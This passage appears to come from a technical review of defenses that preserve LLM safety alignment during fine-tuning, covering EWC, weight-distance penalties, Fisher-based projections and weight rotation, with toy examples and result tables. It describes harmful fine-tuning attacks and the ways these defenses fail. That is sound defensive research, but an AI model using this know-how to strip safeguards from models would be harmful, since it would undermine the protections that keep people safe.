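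| EWC | 52.1 | 48.8 |
| 10 percent safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 82.6 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) prevented just under a fifth of the loss of safety in both models, even with its Fisher scores recomputed for each new domain. Simply mixing in safety examples prevented more of the loss.

### Staying close to the original weights

A cruder penalty treats all weights as equally important and limits only their total distance from the original weights. In May 2026, *Safety Anchor* (unrelated to SafeAnchor) reported a test of this penalty on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers applied it while training the model on 500 harmful examples for 600 steps, and measured the share of 1,000 answers that a classifier rated harmful.

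| Training step | Distance from the original weights | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 8% |
| 600 | 0.88 | 73% |

The model became far more harmful without moving any further from the original. Training without a penalty on 500 harmless movie-review sentences moved the weights by more than 2. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, because two models equally far from the original can behave very differently.

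The experiment is weaker evidence that every limit on distance would fail. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01, so at a distance of 0.9 the penalty added less than 0.01 to the loss. A stricter limit might have prevented the harm, but made useful tasks somewhat harder to learn. The penalty also did not use Fisher scores, so the result does not show that EWC fails in the same way, although the paper groups the two methods together.

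In a further experiment, the researchers gave each adapter a rank of 1, fixed its A matrix to random values and trained only the B matrix on harmful data. In all eight trials, more than 65 percent of answers became harmful, and the eight weight changes were almost at right angles to one another. The researchers conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in the space of possible weights, so blocking a few, as projections do, can't stop an attacker.

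All eight trials succeeded, which is good evidence for that conclusion. The right angles between the weight changes add little evidence, because random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two weight changes BAᵀ with different random A's would be nearly perpendicular even if training found the same B both times. The trials were also less restricted than "rank 1" suggests, since B had about 1.4 million trainable numbers if the adapters covered every linear layer, as in the paper's other experiments.

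The paper's own defense penalizes changes in the model's final hidden state on a few harmful prompts, without directly restricting the weights. With eight prompts and 10 percent harmful training data, an average of 5.7 percent of answers were harmful, compared with 70.7 percent for plain fine-tuning and 52.5 percent for Lisa, a defense that limits how far the weights move. When the researchers applied the penalty at layer 30 instead of layer 32, the final layer, 55.9 percent of answers were harmful on the sentiment task. Like the success of LwF and DER, this supports protecting the model's outputs.

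### How training might bend toward harm

Springer and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a projection might fail even if it starts with exactly the right directions. They begin by noting that ordinary fine-tuning often affects safety, although a simple calculation suggests it hardly should. If safety depends on 100 directions among 7 billion weights, a random step puts, on average, only one part in 70 million of its squared length into those directions.

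Their explanation requires three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: almost all of the Fisher matrix's curvature for safety lies in a few directions, and it is high in each of them.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions.

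The third condition is the new idea. Training follows the downhill gradient g of the new task's loss, and g changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the change in the weights is approximately

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss, and both g and H are taken at the start. The first term avoids the sensitive directions because of condition 2. The second need not, and condition 3 requires its sensitive part, Hg weighted by the square root of the Fisher matrix, to have a size of at least γ. Drift into the sensitive directions therefore grows as t². Safety loss grows as the square of the drift, so Springer and colleagues conclude that it is at least proportional to γ²t⁴. In plain gradient descent, t is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate.

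### An example with two weights

Suppose x is a weight for the new task and y is a weight for safety, both starting at 0. The new task's loss is x + 0.5xy, so its starting gradient is 1 for x and 0 for y, and its cross-curvature is 0.5. The safety loss is 50y², which has a curvature of 100.

At first, training only lowers x. But the gradient for y is 0.5x, so once x is negative, training starts to raise y. After time t, x is about −t and y is about 0.25t².

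| Time t | Drift in y | Safety loss, 50y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Training four times as long makes the drift 16 times as large and the safety loss 256 times as large. A developer who checked safety at t = 0.1 would see almost no loss.

The safety loss grows as t⁴ only if the initial overlap is very small. If the first gradient had pushed y directly with a strength of 0.1, without any coupling, y would have reached 0.01 at t = 0.1 and 0.04 at t = 0.4. The safety loss at t = 0.4 would be the same 0.08, but the loss at t = 0.1 would be 16 times as high, and the loss would grow as t². Real fine-tuning could follow either pattern.

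### When the sensitive directions turn

Springer and colleagues' theorem describes training without any protection. If a defender removes the y part of every update, y stays at 0 and the example produces no safety loss, however strong the coupling is. A fixed projection applied at every step prevents the drift the theorem describes. It can fail only if the sensitive directions rotate, although they call projection a "snapshot" solution that fails unless the defender keeps updating it.

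Changing the safety loss in the example to 50(y − x²/4)² shows what turning does. The Fisher matrix at the starting point stays the same, with a curvature of 100 for y and 0 for x, but the weights with no safety loss now lie along the curve y = x²/4 instead of the line y = 0. The table gives the safety loss at t = 0.4.

| Protection | Straight valley, 50y² | Bent valley, 50(y − x²/4)² |
|---|---|---|
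| None | 0.08 | 0.000008 |
| EWC with λ = 1 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |
| Projection fixed at the start | 0 | 0.08 |
| Projection updated continuously | 0 | 0 |

All three kinds of protection work in the straight valley. In the bent valley, training would have followed the floor without protection, but the fixed projection forces it up the side. This is an extreme case because the bend matches the training path almost exactly, but it shows that fixed protection can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

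The bent valley also shows a gap in the proof of the fourth-power law. All three conditions hold with the same numbers as before, yet the unprotected model loses almost no safety. The proof uses the Fisher formula, whose error can grow as t³. Early in training t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can outweigh the safety loss that the law is supposed to guarantee. An appendix extends the result to turning directions, but only if the coupling is stronger than a term that measures how fast they turn, and in the bent valley it isn't. Springer and colleagues say that computing the necessary second-order terms for a real model takes too much computation to be practical, so nobody knows which case is typical.

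The theorem also assumes that the starting model is optimally safe. The appendix weakens this assumption but still requires that no small change to the model would improve safety in direct proportion to the change's size. A model that still answers some harmful requests may not meet that condition, and fine-tuning could then make it safer.

### What Springer and colleagues measured

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the argument experimentally, but not the fourth-power law. They computed the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. The curvature fell off sharply after the first few directions, as condition 1 requires, but using only 100 answers guaranteed part of this concentration.

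Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They computed an overlap score from each model's weight change and the Fisher matrix, and a judge model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated the harmless datasets from the harmful or deliberately risky ones, but it did not clearly separate out a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had selected because they damage safety. With LoRA, the overlap score did not track harm. They suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't include.

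Even where the score worked, it doesn't show that coupling caused the drift. It measures the final weights, and a direct push toward harm could have produced the same ones. Testing the law would require measuring safety loss at many points during training and checking whether it grows as t⁴.

The results also count against the claim that safety loss is inevitable. Llama's harmfulness rating was 1.11 before LoRA training and 1.10 after training on either dialogue summaries or math problems. Qwen's rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after training on the same math problems.

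*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) defines a measurement that could help here. It compares how much safety changes per unit of movement in a chosen direction near the original weights with how much it changes per unit of movement along the path training takes. A large difference would mean that importance scores from the original model were out of date.

### Updating or restructuring what is protected

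The directions that matter for safety can turn as the weights change, so a projection that protects them has to be updated during training. SafeAnchor comes closest to doing this. It uses 500 safety examples to find the main Fisher directions of the LoRA weights, then removes most of each task update along those directions. After each domain, it recomputes the directions and merges them with the old ones. It keeps them fixed within a domain, so the projection can become outdated before the next recomputation.

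It is unclear how much the projection contributes to the high safety scores of Guo, Wu and Yiu's method, because they also penalize changes in the model's answers to the 500 examples throughout training and retrain the model on safety data if its refusal rate falls too far. The retraining was needed in only 3 of 15 domain adaptations, but the penalty was always active, and other defenses that limit changes to a model's answers have worked well by themselves.

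Other methods update less or address a different problem:

- *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) protects guard models, which screen text for harmful content. It updates the weight given to each protected direction every 50 steps but keeps the directions themselves fixed. What it calls Fisher weights are average squared activations, which involve no gradients, so they show how active a direction is rather than how much the output depends on it.
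- *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) refreshes its directions at regular intervals during training. It does so to protect general abilities while a model learns safety, which is the reverse problem.
- Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, split each LoRA update into a safety part and a task part and penalize the safety part more heavily where the Fisher curvature is high. They report up to 50 percent less loss of safety. But they define the Fisher matrix using the task loss, so the directions it ranks highest are those that matter most for the new task. They chose the protected ones after finding that changes along them reduced refusals.

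WSR-Tune, the method in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, rotates each weight matrix so that its columns line up with the main patterns of activation during refusals. It then freezes the 10 percent of rotated weights with the largest safety gradients and trains the rest. In one test on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 53.8 percent with nothing frozen, 34.0 percent with 10 percent of the original weights frozen, and 14.7 percent with WSR-Tune.

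The advantage was much smaller in a second test, on Llama-2-7B-chat after math training:

| Training | Attack success | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important original weights frozen | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Important rotated weights frozen | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the benefit here came from freezing important weights. The rotation added 2.3 points of safety but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Freezing 1 percent of the rotated weights worked as well as freezing 10 percent, so it is unclear how much freezing matters in these coordinates. Common optimizers such as Adam scale each coordinate separately, so rotating the weights changes the training path even when nothing is frozen. Training with the rotation but without freezing would separate the two effects.

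In the main comparisons, WSR-Tune had the best combined safety and task results on all six models, which have 3 to 13 billion parameters. Those comparisons used ordinary task data, and the method computes its coordinates only once, so the results do not show whether the protection would survive harmful training. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, takes the suitably cautious position that users should test whether safety is separable from other abilities in their own model.
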